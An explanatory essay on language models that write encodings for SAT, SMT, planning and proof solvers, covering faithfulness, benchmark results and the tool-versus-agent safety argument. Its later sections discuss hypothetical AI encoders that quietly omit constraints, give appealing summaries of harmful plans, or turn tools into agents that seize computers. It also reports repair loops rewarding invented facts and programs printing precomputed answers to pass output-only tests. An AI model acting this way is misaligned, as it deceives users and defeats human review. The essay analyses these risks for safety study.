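# Language models that write the problems symbolic solvers solve

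## What a solver does and what an encoding is

A symbolic solver is a program that searches for an answer to a formally stated problem, or checks one. Computer scientists have built them since the 1960s, and people use them to plan deliveries, draw up timetables, find bugs in software and check mathematical proofs. A solver's input is an encoding, which is written in a formal language rather than ordinary prose and sets out the variables, actions, constraints, goals, axioms or theorem statement, depending on the kind of solver. For most of that history the encoder, meaning whoever writes the encoding, was a person trained in the formal language. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly given the job to language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

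### A problem with two solutions

Here is a very small encoding:

(a or b) and not (a and b)

The letters a and b can each be true or false, which leaves four cases to try.

| a | b | a or b | not (a and b) | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | false |
| true | false | true | true | **true** |
| false | true | true | true | **true** |
| false | false | false | true | false |

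So the formula has two solutions. Finding one is an instance of the Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT. A SAT solver takes such a formula and returns either an assignment that makes it true or "unsatisfiable". If the encoder also requires a and b to have the same value, the solver returns "unsatisfiable". With two variables, the table is easy to check by hand, but it doubles in length with each new variable, and at 100 variables it has about 10^30 rows. Solvers use shortcuts to avoid checking every row, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

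The formula doesn't specify what a and b stand for. Suppose a manager writes "Dana or Luis should cover the front desk on Monday", and a stands for Dana covering it and b for Luis covering it. The formula above is right if the manager wants exactly one of them there. If both would be fine, the right formula is "a or b", which has a third solution. A SAT solver handles either formula correctly, but its answer doesn't show which one the manager wanted.

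### What other solvers take in and give back

A planner takes a description of the possible actions, the starting facts and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions. Most research planners read PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, in which a domain file lists the actions and a problem file gives the objects, starting facts and goal. The survey *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) defines a valid plan as one in which the first action's preconditions hold at the start, each later action's preconditions hold in the state the previous action produced, and the goal holds at the end. Its example is a delivery truck with the actions "load", "unload" and "move".

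An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver extends SAT solving beyond true-or-false variables. SMT-LIB (2026), the initiative behind the standard input language for these solvers, defines the task as checking whether a formula is satisfiable given some background theory, such as arithmetic or the theory of arrays. This lets an encoder write "x + y = 10 and x > y" directly. The solver returns "sat" if it has found a solution, "unsat" if it has proved there is none, and "unknown" if the search was inconclusive. Constraint solvers do a similar job for problems such as timetables. They take variables, the values each may have and the constraints on them, and return values that meet every constraint.

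Software that looks for solutions can also prove claims. Microsoft's *Propositional Logic*, a guide to the SMT solver Z3, explains that a formula is true in every case exactly when its negation has no solution. To prove a claim, the encoder therefore asserts the assumptions together with the negation of the claim. If the solver returns "unsat", the claim follows from the assumptions.

A proof assistant takes a theorem statement and a proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, started in 2013 by Leonardo de Moura, who also created Z3. A small core program called the kernel does the final check of each proof. Lean can fill in many routine steps itself, but a person or a language model usually has to supply the main steps.

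### Soundness, and where it stops

A solver is sound if whatever it reports follows from its encoding. If a sound SAT solver returns an assignment, that assignment makes the formula true. If a sound planner returns a plan, the plan's actions, as the encoding describes them, lead from the encoding's starting facts to its goal. An accepted Lean proof shows that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and its imports. Soundness does not guarantee an answer, since a solver that returned "unknown" for every problem would still be sound.

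Users often do not have to assume that a solver is sound. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the solver returns a certificate with its verdict, and a separate program checks the certificate. If the verdict is "satisfiable", the certificate can be the assignment, which the checker tests against each clause. If it is "unsatisfiable", the certificate can be a proof, and the checker verifies every step.

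The solver's guarantees apply to the formula it is given, but they don't cover whether that formula is the right one. An encoding can therefore be valid without being faithful. It is valid if it parses, runs and the solver accepts it, and faithful if it means what the person who posed the problem meant. A program can test validity using the rules of the formal language, but testing faithfulness requires knowing what the person meant, which the encoding does not record.

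The names in an encoding can suggest meanings that the solver does not use. A human reader will take a PDDL predicate called "door-open" to be about doors, but according to the guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, predicates (apart from equality) "have no intrinsic meaning". The planner works from which actions change a predicate and which objects it is true of at the start. Renaming "door-open" to "p17" throughout would leave the planning problem unchanged.

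Trained people also write valid encodings that are unfaithful. One feature of the SMT-LIB standard makes this mistake easy. An encoder can use a placeholder for "any type of value" to assert that every type has exactly one member. Someone who wants to say instead that at least one type has more than one member might naturally put "not" in front. But the solver treats the assertion as a separate copy for each type, so the negated version states that *every* type has more than one member. Both versions are valid. The standard advises special care in such cases to ensure that the asserted formula "matches the intent".

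Researchers who test language models as encoders therefore tend to report two numbers: the share of encodings that run, and the share of those that lead to the correct answer. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), a paper on translating logic problems for solvers, follows this convention. The second number is only a proxy for faithfulness, since a wrong encoding can give the right answer by luck. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) sets the same two requirements for autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical prose into a formal language. The proof assistant must accept the output, and the output must preserve the intended mathematics.

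The gap between the two properties can be large, though it is hard to measure. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, write problem files in PDDL 2.1, a version of the language with numbers and durations. In the better of two set-ups, 73% of the files passed every automatic check, including a review by a second call to the same model, but only 7% matched the reference file. Matching is a strict test, because a file can differ from the reference and still be faithful. The researchers also read 24 outputs from across their experiments by hand, and judged 3 of the 12 that the reviewing model had accepted to be unfaithful. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the share of accepted files that are unfaithful is well above zero and well below what the 7% figure would imply.

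### Contradictory axioms and empty specifications

Two kinds of unfaithful encoding deserve special attention, because each can make a solver report success for no good reason.

An encoding that contradicts itself can be used to prove any claim. Suppose its axioms include both A and not-A, and someone wants to prove an unrelated claim B. From A it follows that "A or B" is true. Not-A rules out the first half, so B must be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), classical logic and most of the standard alternatives allow this. Paraconsistent logics don't, but Lean and the SMT-LIB language do not use them.

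In a worked example in the Lean reference manual, a user declares a false statement as an axiom and then proves in one line that 2 = 5. Lean tracks which axioms each proof depends on, so a reader can inspect the list, but Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the others. The SMT-LIB standard permits a less visible contradiction, a recursive definition in which f(x) equals "not f(x)". No such function can exist, so the definition makes the whole encoding unsatisfiable, but it passes the type check, the only check the standard requires of its content.

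A contradiction does more harm when the user is trying to prove a claim than when they want a solution. If the constraints on a timetable contradict each other, the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the user will probably look for the mistake. In a proof, "unsatisfiable" is the result the user hopes for, and contradictory assumptions produce it whatever the claim is. A simple precaution is to run the solver on the assumptions alone, since the proof is worthless if they have no solution.

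The other kind of encoding requires too little. The specification is the part of an encoding that defines which results or behaviours are acceptable, and every assignment meets the specification "a or not a". Logicians call success of this sort vacuous. Realistic cases are less obvious. Someone might specify a sorting program by requiring only that each item in the output be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because the encoder forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. In planning, if the encoder leaves out the one goal that was not already true at the start, the empty plan is a correct solution.

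Both mistakes occur because adding a constraint can only remove solutions, and dropping one can only add them. A proof therefore becomes easier when the assumptions are stronger or the claim is weaker, and soundness doesn't protect against either change.

### From a request in prose to an answer in prose

Many systems now use a language model to write problems for a solver. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) lists Logic-LM, SatLM and LINC for logical reasoning and LLM+P for planning, and observes that this arrangement moves the main difficulty from solving the problem to translating it faithfully. A typical pipeline has five steps, shown here with the manager's request.

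1. **Request.** The manager writes that Dana or Luis should cover the desk. There is no guarantee here, and the sentence is already ambiguous.
2. **Encoding.** A language model turns the sentence into a formula. It may choose "exactly one" or "at least one", and nothing guarantees that it chooses as the manager would.
3. **Validity check and repair.** A parser or type checker reads the formula. If it finds an error, the message goes back to the language model, which tries again. A pass guarantees that the encoding is well formed.
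4. **Solving.** The solver returns an assignment or reports that there is none. Its answer follows from the encoding, and this is the step that soundness covers.
5. **Answer.** A language model tells the manager in prose who will be at the desk. No certificate covers that sentence.

The repair loop in step 3 helps with validity but can reduce faithfulness. In Rosa and colleagues' pipeline, the language model gets up to three attempts, with feedback from a parser, a check against the domain file, a planner, a plan validator and the reviewing language model. On one group of classical planning problems, repair raised the share of accepted files from 40% to 42% but lowered the share that matched the reference from 67% to 57%. Presumably the reviewing model flagged errors in correct files, and the encoding model then changed them.

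In step 5, a language model can report the solver's result the wrong way round. For example, engineers who check a system for safety often encode the search for a violation, so "unsatisfiable" means that no violation exists, but the model may report that the system is unsafe. Huang and Deng show that for yes-or-no questions a fixed rule can translate the verdict into the final answer. When this rule replaces the language model's own conclusion, the answer is correct whenever the encoding is faithful and the solver's verdict is sound.

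### Proposing the answer or writing the encoding

A language model could also skip the solver and write a plan or solution itself. Tantakoun and colleagues distinguish language models used as planners, which propose the actions, from those used as modelers, which write the encoding and leave the search to a symbolic planner. They consider modelers more promising because a language model that plans from start to finish can't guarantee that its plans are sound.

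In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three language models in both roles on a standard puzzle in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. The problems had 5 to 100 blocks. As planners, all three models had fallen to 20% accuracy or worse by 30 blocks. They did far better as encoders. Google's Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 100% up to 100 blocks, while the older Qwen2.5-Coder stayed above 70% until 80 blocks and dropped to 30% at 100.

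Planning is a much larger task than encoding, which explains much of this. With n blocks there are about n² possible facts of the form "this block is on that one", so 30 blocks give about 900 facts and 2^900 combinations of them. Most of those combinations are physically impossible, but a planner still has to find a path through the rest. The encoder only has to list the facts that hold at the start and those that should hold at the end, which takes a few dozen lines. Stronger language models could presumably plan with more than 30 blocks, but the number of states would still grow much faster than the length of the encoding.

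The comparison somewhat favors the encoders because Jiang and colleagues supplied the domain file, the language models had to write only the problem file, and the English descriptions matched the PDDL almost line by line. On the larger problems the planner ran out of time, so the researchers compared each problem file with the correct one and counted a perfect match as a solved problem. They also found errors in Qwen's files: 64% had extra starting facts and 57% had missing goals. A file with a missing goal can be valid, but it gives the planner an easier problem than the one described.

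The two roles can also overlap. A language model can propose a plan and have a validator check it, which restores a guarantee, but someone still has to write an encoding of the actions and the goal for the validator. A language model told to write only the encoding may solve the problem anyway. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 attempts by three language models that write out their reasoning before the program. In 85% of the attempts, the model tried out or ruled out values in its reasoning, which was supposed to be the solver's job.

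Solving the problem in advance was usually only wasted effort, because the program then computed the answer afresh. But 47 of the 1,791 programs that ran printed an answer they had not computed, and 40 of those came from one language model on one set of problems. Such a program does no search, so the solver's guarantee doesn't apply to its answer. When the answer in the reasoning was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it was correct, against 32% of the 84 that searched independently. When it was right, the programs that printed it passed the usual test, which compares only outputs and so could not detect them. Instructions not to solve the problem in advance reduced the behaviour by only about a quarter. Replacing the problem's values with placeholders, and giving the program the values only when it ran, removed 97% of it with no loss of accuracy.

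## The argument that solvers are safe because a person writes the problem

A SAT solver can solve formulas with far more possible assignments than anyone could list, and chess engines have beaten the best human players for decades. Few people consider either dangerous. The usual explanation is that both are tools that search for an answer to a problem a person has set, and the person then decides what to do with the answer. This explanation rests on several assumptions, most of them about the person.

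### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tools in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). The institute he was criticizing expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer far more intelligent than people in every relevant way, to act on its own goals. He thought AGI could instead work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

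In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarizes the calculation for the user, including the likely effects of A and of other actions that score well. He wrote that programmers can separate these two steps in nearly all existing software, such as the chess engine Rybka. A tool also takes D as fixed, so if more data would help, it can suggest collecting some and leave the decision to people. Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone.

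Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute. *Tool AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, summarizes his main point as that tools raise similar difficulties of specification and safety. The summary in Karnofsky's second step is one of those difficulties. Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, pointed out that a real plan would consist of small steps, such as funding a certain laboratory or emailing a certain politician. A reader who asked a superintelligent tool how to prevent human suffering would pick "cure all diseases" over "kill all humans", but would have to rely on the tool's summary to know where the steps led. A tool that chose summaries for their appeal could give a terrible plan an attractive one.

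In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong (2014) added that the AI itself is usually its owner's most useful resource. The best plan for almost any goal may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

Neither of Armstrong's arguments applies to an ordinary solver, because both require a tool whose search covers its readers or itself. No assignment to the two variables in the front-desk formula describes the manager's reaction or a change to the solver.

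### The five premises

Karnofsky's essay was about AGI, and it leans mostly on the fixed data set and on the user's freedom to ignore the result. A full argument for the safety of solvers needs more than that. It seems to have five premises:

1. The solver can reach only what the encoding represents.
2. The encoder understands the encoding.
3. The encoder means it to be harmless.
4. Each new problem needs fresh human work, which limits range and speed.
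5. The answer does nothing until a person acts on it.

Only premise 1 describes the solver. Premises 2, 3 and 4 describe the encoder, and premise 5 describes what happens to the answer afterwards.

Premise 1 explains why search power alone doesn't make a chess engine dangerous. People can fully describe chess, including every legal move and what counts as a win. An engine with a thousand times the computing power would only search further along the same tree of moves. A human player could also win by bribing the opponent, but no move in the engine's tree represents a bribe. A general AI with knowledge of the outside world, asked to win the same game, might well consider bribery because its search isn't limited to chess moves.

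One commenter on Armstrong's 2012 post took premise 1 close to its limit by proposing a "Math Oracle". The program would receive a set of axioms and a target statement, look for a proof or disproof, and return to its initial state after each problem. The commenter considered it safe, even though it could rewrite its own code, because nobody could work out what our world is like from some axioms and a description of an idealized computer. Another commenter replied that the oracle's usefulness depends on how much knowledge of the world people give it. With only abstract mathematics it would prove theorems, with physics it could do engineering, and with detailed knowledge of Earth and its people it could become very dangerous.

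Premise 4 appears in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage quoted in Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Bostrom argues that nobody could write special-purpose software for every task in a modern economy, and that the tasks would change before the work was finished. He takes this as a reason to expect demand for general intelligence, but it also means that solvers will work on only a small part of what people do as long as people have to write each problem by hand.

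### Harmful answers to problems that people wrote

The argument had weaknesses before language models. Suppose the manager wants the cheapest roster for a front desk that is open day and night, and the encoder, a trained person, forgets to require rest between shifts. If Dana earns less than Luis, the cheapest roster has Dana at the desk for all 168 hours of the week, which is the correct solution to the problem as written. A program that settled for any reasonably cheap roster might have returned an acceptable one by luck, but a solver that finds the true minimum will break the forgotten rule whenever that saves money.

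Encoders can also leave out whole categories of effects. The forum post *what are the known difficulties with this alignment approach* proposes drawing a boundary around part of the world and describing a goal inside it. For example, a fusion plant would be described as something that takes in water and produces helium and electricity. A search then chooses the actions that best match the description. A reply grants that the encoder may have included radiation, but asks about toxic chemicals, waste heat and interference from the magnets. If no variable stands for waste heat, the search can't take it into account, but the finished plant will still produce it. Premise 1 limits what the solver searches over, but not what happens when someone carries out the answer.

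A faithful encoding can also have a harmful answer if the person didn't know what to ask for. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (Wentworth, 2020), a well-meaning user asks a future language model to design a fusion generator and never thinks to ask whether the design would make it easier to build a bomb. Wentworth concludes that the system's designers have to ask at least some of the right questions in advance. Doing so is still better than relying on every user to ask them every time.

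In the most extreme version, Bostrom imagines a programmer who states only a formal criterion of success and leaves the rest to a very powerful search. The search might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it. He suspects that the safety of tools might be illusory, because a tool versatile enough to replace an agent would need powerful internal planning.

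Defenders of solvers can reply that narrow domains don't contain such plans. The roster encoding has no action for buying computers, and its worst answer is a roster that the manager will reject on sight. A commenter on Armstrong's 2014 post made a similar point about Google Maps, which might send a driver through a neighborhood with high crime. The driver knows this can happen, and the commenter was seriously worried only about systems that search over changes to themselves. Someone in the fusion discussion suggested dividing the problem into subtasks that people can check, such as building one auxiliary power system from a given set of parts.

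This reply seems right for chess and nearly right for rosters, but a narrow domain limits the kind of harm more than the amount. If an encoding covers only the valves of a chemical plant, a bad answer could still kill people. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), makes the general point by comparing a chainsaw with a pet tiger. The chainsaw lacks the tiger's inherent danger, but being a tool doesn't make it safe.

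The argument also depends on someone keeping the domain narrow. People did so partly because writing encodings by hand is slow, which made it impractical to encode something as large as an economy in PDDL. The long and mostly uneventful use of solvers is therefore good evidence about their safety on narrow problems written by specialists, but much weaker evidence about their safety on whatever a language model can write.

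### The premises with a language model as encoder

Premise 1 is still true, because it follows from what a solver is. But it was reassuring mainly because a person had decided what the encoding would represent. When a language model writes the list of actions, the language model sets the solver's limits. If a user asks for a plan to cut a company's costs, the language model might include actions for dismissing staff, renting servers or running other programs. The solver could then combine these in ways the user never considered. Armstrong's 2014 argument applies again if one of those actions is "run this solver on another problem".

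The limits set by an encoding also apply to only one search. If the solver reports that no roster meets the constraints, the language model can drop a constraint or add an action and try again. Premise 1 does not limit the series of searches as a whole.

**Premise 2** was never quite true of people. Karnofsky's own essay quotes Wei Dai's comment that security proofs in cryptography often fail because the formal definition of security was wrong, even after decades of research. For a language model, "understands" needs a testable meaning. A reasonable one is that the encoder can predict which answers the encoding allows, and would notice that it allows one in which Dana works all week.

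The results so far vary a great deal with the task, as the contrast between Jiang and colleagues' block puzzles and Rosa and colleagues' problem files showed. Accuracy figures also don't capture whether anyone has read the encoding. When a person wrote it, at least one person had, and having to choose between "exactly one" and "at least one" could send that person back to the manager with a question. A language model can make the same choice without anyone knowing there was a choice to make.

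One of the two worries covered by Premise 3 is about users with bad intentions. Solvers never offered protection against these users, but they once needed training in the formal language, or help from someone who had it and might refuse. Aguirre's chapter describes the same change for chemical weapons. A person could hire a team of chemists today, but would have to find them, pay them and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. A language model can also refuse, so how much protection is left depends on how reliably it does.

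The other worry is that the encoder may have aims of its own. Karnofsky called it a category error to describe a tool as "wanting" something, which is surely right for a SAT solver but less clear for a language model. Gwern had considered it mostly theoretical that a tool might develop agent-like behavior, until seeing how well GPT-3, an early large language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. An encoder with its own aim could leave out one constraint without interfering with the solver, and the omission would look like an ordinary mistake. The solver's design has no bearing on whether any language model does this, which has to be tested by experiment.

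Language models weaken **Premise 4** most directly. Gwern's essay uses Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one step of a process can save no more time than that step took. Suppose a specialist needs eight hours to write an encoding and the solver needs one minute to solve it. An infinitely fast solver would shorten the job from 481 minutes to 480. If a language model writes the encoding in a minute, the job takes two minutes, which is about 240 times as fast. When people wrote the encodings, even great improvements in solvers had little effect on how many new problems they could pose.

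The gain in range may matter more than the gain in speed, because the same language model can move from rosters to chemistry without retraining. How much people still limit the use of solvers depends on how often they have to correct or approve the encodings. Where faithful encodings are rare, checking and correcting could be most of the work, but users who can't read PDDL may skip it.

**Premise 5** doesn't logically depend on who writes the encoding. A person can review answers to machine-written problems, and software already acts on answers to problems that people wrote, as when an engine controller adjusts a car's fuel mixture without the driver's approval. One commenter on Armstrong's 2014 post described the path from question-answerer to tool to agent as ordinary process automation. Language models make the step from tool to agent easy, since a model that can call a solver can often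 be connected to the email account or ordering system that would carry out the plan.

Even when a person approves each answer, the approval can become a formality. Gwern expects users to check less as they trust a tool more, and points to "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of engines. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, they mainly chose among the engine's suggestions. From about 2007, players increasingly won by exploiting human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. Once engines were good, human approval became a source of errors, which gave players a reason to drop it.

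Approval also helps only if the user can see the harm in the answer. Anyone can see that Dana has every shift, but most readers can't interpret a list of ten thousand valve settings. A user given such a list will probably read the language model's explanation instead. Armstrong's worry about summaries therefore applies fully here, although it didn't apply to a solver used alone.

### Judging the solver or the whole system

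The solver itself is as safe as it was when a person encoded the problem, because its code and soundness haven't changed. But nobody uses the solver alone. A general planning tool of the kind Karnofsky had in mind needs four parts: something that works out what the user wants, a world model (a formal description of what actions are possible and what they cause), a search for the best plan, and an explanation of the result. In the pipelines described earlier, the language model supplies every part except the search.

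The parts also make up for each other's weaknesses. A solver alone can't process a request in English. Language models can, but those that Jiang and colleagues tested planned poorly on their own. Together they accept requests on any subject the language model can formalize, and search more deeply than the language model could alone. Having a SAT solver as one part doesn't show that the system is narrow, just as the simplicity of each transistor in a processor doesn't show what the processor can be programmed to do.

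Bostrom's concern about powerful search also makes more sense for a language model and solver combined than for a solver alone. He described software that plans its own search, deciding which areas to explore first and what data to gather. A SAT solver manages its search too, but only by choosing which variables to try next. In the combined system, the language model decides which problem to pose, reads the result and poses another, and any plan to acquire more computers would come from that loop.

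Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) presents Eric Drexler's argument that specialized services would be safer than general agents. It gives the example of Google Translate and AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, which were two different AIs, and argues that there was no reason to write a single AI that did both. Solvers are still separate in this sense, but a single language model can now connect many of them by writing their input.

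Aguirre's chapter is more favorable to combinations. It proposes composite systems in which no component comes close to AGI and only the whole is both general and highly capable, arranged so that people can monitor how the components work together. A solver pipeline has an advantage here over a language model that plans from start to finish, because its language model passes the encoding to the solver as text that people and programs can inspect before the search begins. If the solver is sound and its answer would still do harm, the fault is in the encoding or in the request behind it.

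So safety has to be judged for the whole system, whose range isn't always as wide as the language model's and depends on which parts of the encoding the model may write. If a specialist supplies the domain file and the language model fills in only objects, starting facts and goals, every plan consists of actions that a person chose, and premises 1 and 2 still support much of the safety argument. A missing goal can spoil the plan, but it can't add a new kind of action. If the language model also writes the actions, plans can include any action it can describe. Mathematics has a similar division. The Math Oracle was supposed to be safe because it contained no information beyond its axioms. That is still a fair description of Lean's kernel, but the language model that writes the proofs was also trained on text about the rest of the world.

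Aguirre's test for a system with some autonomy is whether it has a guaranteed limit on what it can do, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. A certificate checker can come close to providing this for a solver's answer. For the whole system, the probability of failure would also have to account for unfaithful encodings, whose frequency can vary with the language model, the formal language and the subject of the request.

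## Language models writing planning domains

A mistake in a PDDL problem file spoils only one task, but a mistake in the domain file can spoil every task in that domain, because the planner builds all its plans from the actions listed there. Systems that use language models as encoders differ mainly in how much of the two files the language model writes.

### One action with a line missing

Suppose a robot has to get into a laboratory that has a burglar alarm, and the keypad for the alarm is in the corridor outside. A domain file might describe entering the laboratory like this:

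```
(:action enter-lab
  :parameters (?r)
  :precondition (and (in-corridor ?r) (alarm-off))
  :effect (and (in-lab ?r) (not (in-corridor ?r))))
```

The parameter ?r stands for any robot. The precondition lists the facts that must hold before the robot can act, and the effect lists the facts that the action makes true or false. The domain has one other action, switch-off-alarm, which requires the robot to be in the corridor and makes "alarm-off" true.

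Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, give the standard definition behind this notation. A state s is the set of facts that are true at some moment. Each action a has a set of preconditions, a set add(a) of facts it makes true and a set del(a) of facts it makes false. If s contains all the preconditions, the action leads to the state

(s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

In the problem file, the robot starts in the corridor and should end up in the laboratory. The file doesn't list "alarm-off" among the starting facts, so the planner treats the alarm as on. The shortest plan has two steps.

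| Step | Action | Facts true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | in-corridor |
| 1 | switch-off-alarm | in-corridor, alarm-off |
| 2 | enter-lab | in-lab, alarm-off |

If "(alarm-off)" is deleted from the precondition, the file still parses, and the shortest plan is "enter-lab" alone. That plan is correct for the encoding, but a robot that follows it sets off the alarm. A plan validator would accept the plan too, because it checks each action in turn against the same domain file.

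The opposite mistake, which makes the domain too strict, is much easier to notice because it often leaves the planner without a solution. If the encoder omits "alarm-off" from the effects of switch-off-alarm, no sequence of actions reaches the laboratory, and the planner reports that there is no plan. A domain that is too loose only makes the problem easier to solve, so the planner doesn't report a failure.

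### The problem file only

The most cautious design, used by LLM+P (Liu and colleagues, 2023), leaves the domain file to a person. According to *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), LLM+P needs a ready-made domain file and an example description with its matching problem file. The language model writes the problem file for a new description, and an ordinary planner searches for a plan. The language model can't drop the alarm precondition, but it can wrongly list "alarm-off" among the starting facts, and the robot will then enter with the alarm still on.

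*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), calls specification the bottleneck and reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL were semantically correct on one benchmark. The two figures come from Planetarium and are the scores of two language models. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 24.8% with no special training, and Google's Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, scored 34.2% after further training on the benchmark's training problems.

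Planetarium pairs 145,918 English descriptions with problem files in three domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Some descriptions list every fact, while others summarize, such as by giving the goal as having all the blocks in one tower. The language model receives the domain file along with the description.

Scoring is hard because goals that are written differently can mean the same thing. If a goal says where every block should end up, the robot arm must be empty whether or not the file mentions it. Zuo and colleagues therefore wrote a program that adds every fact that must hold in all reachable goal states. To compare two files, the program then turns each into a graph of objects and facts and looks for a one-to-one matching of objects under which the two graphs are the same. Adding the missing facts requires separate rules for each domain, so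 the test works only for domains where someone has written them.

By this test, 96.1% of GPT-4o's files parsed, 94.4% had a solution and 24.8% were correct. For about 70 of every 100 descriptions, a planner would therefore have returned a plan based on an incorrect file. Some of those files still described the right task. Many errors came from declaring object types in domains that have no types, perhaps because the language models had seen typed versions of the same domains in training. Accuracy rose a good deal when the researchers ignored types. A strict check against the domain file could catch a type error but would miss a wrong goal.

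The figure is also from 2024. Rosa and colleagues, whose repair pipeline came up earlier, ran three newer language models on about 60 Planetarium problems each. These are the results without a worked example in the prompt, after up to three attempts:

| Language model | Tested by | Parsed | Had a plan | Same problem as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Zuo and colleagues | 96% | 94% | 25% |
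| GPT-4.1-mini | Rosa and colleagues | 100% | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | Rosa and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Rosa and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. GPT-4o had one attempt and was tested on the full set, which includes many large problems, while the later sample seems to have consisted mostly of smaller ones. But GPT-4.1-mini did about as badly on that sample as GPT-4o had on the full set, so the sample can't have been trivial. GPT-5.5 scored 93% and Opus 4.7 scored 97% on the first attempt, so the repair loop doesn't explain the improvement either. On simple domains with a correct domain file, the strongest language models now write faithful problem files nearly every time, and the range in the 2026 review no longer describes them fairly.

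It is less clear how well the models write PDDL 2.1. Without a worked example in the prompt, the pipeline accepted 98% of GPT-5.5's files and 93% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% and 25%, respectively, matched the reference. No equivalence test exists for these domains, so the researchers used a stricter comparison that allows only for renamed objects. Some of the mismatches are probably differences in convention. On three classical domains, under the same comparison, adding one example file from another task raised GPT-5.5's match rate from 67% to 98%, but Opus 4.7's only from 61% to 67%. Such a file shows how the benchmark's files are usually laid out, but not what a new request means.

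The pipeline's reviewing language model doesn't reliably identify faithful files. In the audit of 24 files, its verdicts matched the human readers' on 13, about as many as expected by chance, and 8 of the 12 files it rejected were faithful.

If a repair loop stops as soon as the planner finds a plan, the language model may invent facts to make the problem solvable. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a loop in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*. In one delivery problem they describe, the language model omitted a connection between two places. The planner found no plan, the feedback identified the gap, and the language model added the connection. This repair is correct if the connection exists. If it doesn't, the system should tell the user that the delivery is impossible, but the stopping rule rewards the language model for inventing the connection.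 The test set couldn't reveal this problem because every task in it had a solution.

In that study, the repair loop made little difference. Before training, planners could solve only 9.7% of the parseable files written by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Training on correct examples raised this to 80.1%, and adding the loop raised it only to 80.7%.

### The domain, with people correcting it

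In Guan and colleagues' 2023 system, the language model also writes the domain file. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, including Guan, describe the process in *Position* (2024). The language model suggests actions with their preconditions and effects, and human experts criticize and approve them. A planner can then use the approved file for any number of tasks, so the experts are needed only once per domain. Kambhampati and colleagues compare the language model to the "knowledge engineer" of older AI projects, whose job was to get knowledge from experts and put it into a formal language.

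This design protects against the missing alarm precondition only if the expert notices that the line is missing. Measuring the quality of the finished domains also takes human effort. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026) note in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* that Guan and colleagues relied on human reviewers for this. They replace the reviewers with an automatic comparison against a human-written reference domain.

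The comparison runs in both directions. A planner produces a set of plans P from the reference domain and a set P′ from the generated one, and a validator tests each set in the other domain. The score is

½ × (share of P that works in the generated domain + share of P′ that works in the reference domain)

In the laboratory example, suppose P contains only the two-step plan and P′ contains both the two-step plan and "enter-lab" alone. The two-step plan works in both domains, so the first share is 1. The one-step plan fails in the reference domain, so the second share is ½ and the score is 75%. If the test checked only whether known good plans still worked, the faulty domain would score 100%.

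Oswald and colleagues also used reference domains to give the language model two kinds of corrective feedback. Plan feedback runs known good plans in the generated domain and reports any step that fails. It would find nothing wrong in the laboratory example, since removing a precondition never stops a good plan from working. Landmark feedback uses landmarks, which are sets of actions from which every correct plan must include at least one. Switching off the alarm is a landmark, and the one-step plan doesn't include it, so this feedback would report that something is missing.

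The experiments tested GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-chat on eight domains, some of them new, with 20 trials for each combination of domain, language model and method. GPT-5-mini's average score was 54% without feedback and 71% when the program sent one randomly chosen landmark message at a time. The number of perfect domains the model wrote rose from 17 to 35 out of 160.

The researchers also tried a search that explores several corrections at once and continues from the most promising domain. It brought GPT-5-mini's average with landmark feedback only to 72%, and the number of perfect domains fell to 27. One reason may be that the search measures progress by counting the known good plans that fail, and stops when none do. A missing precondition doesn't make any of those plans fail, so the search can stop without fixing it.

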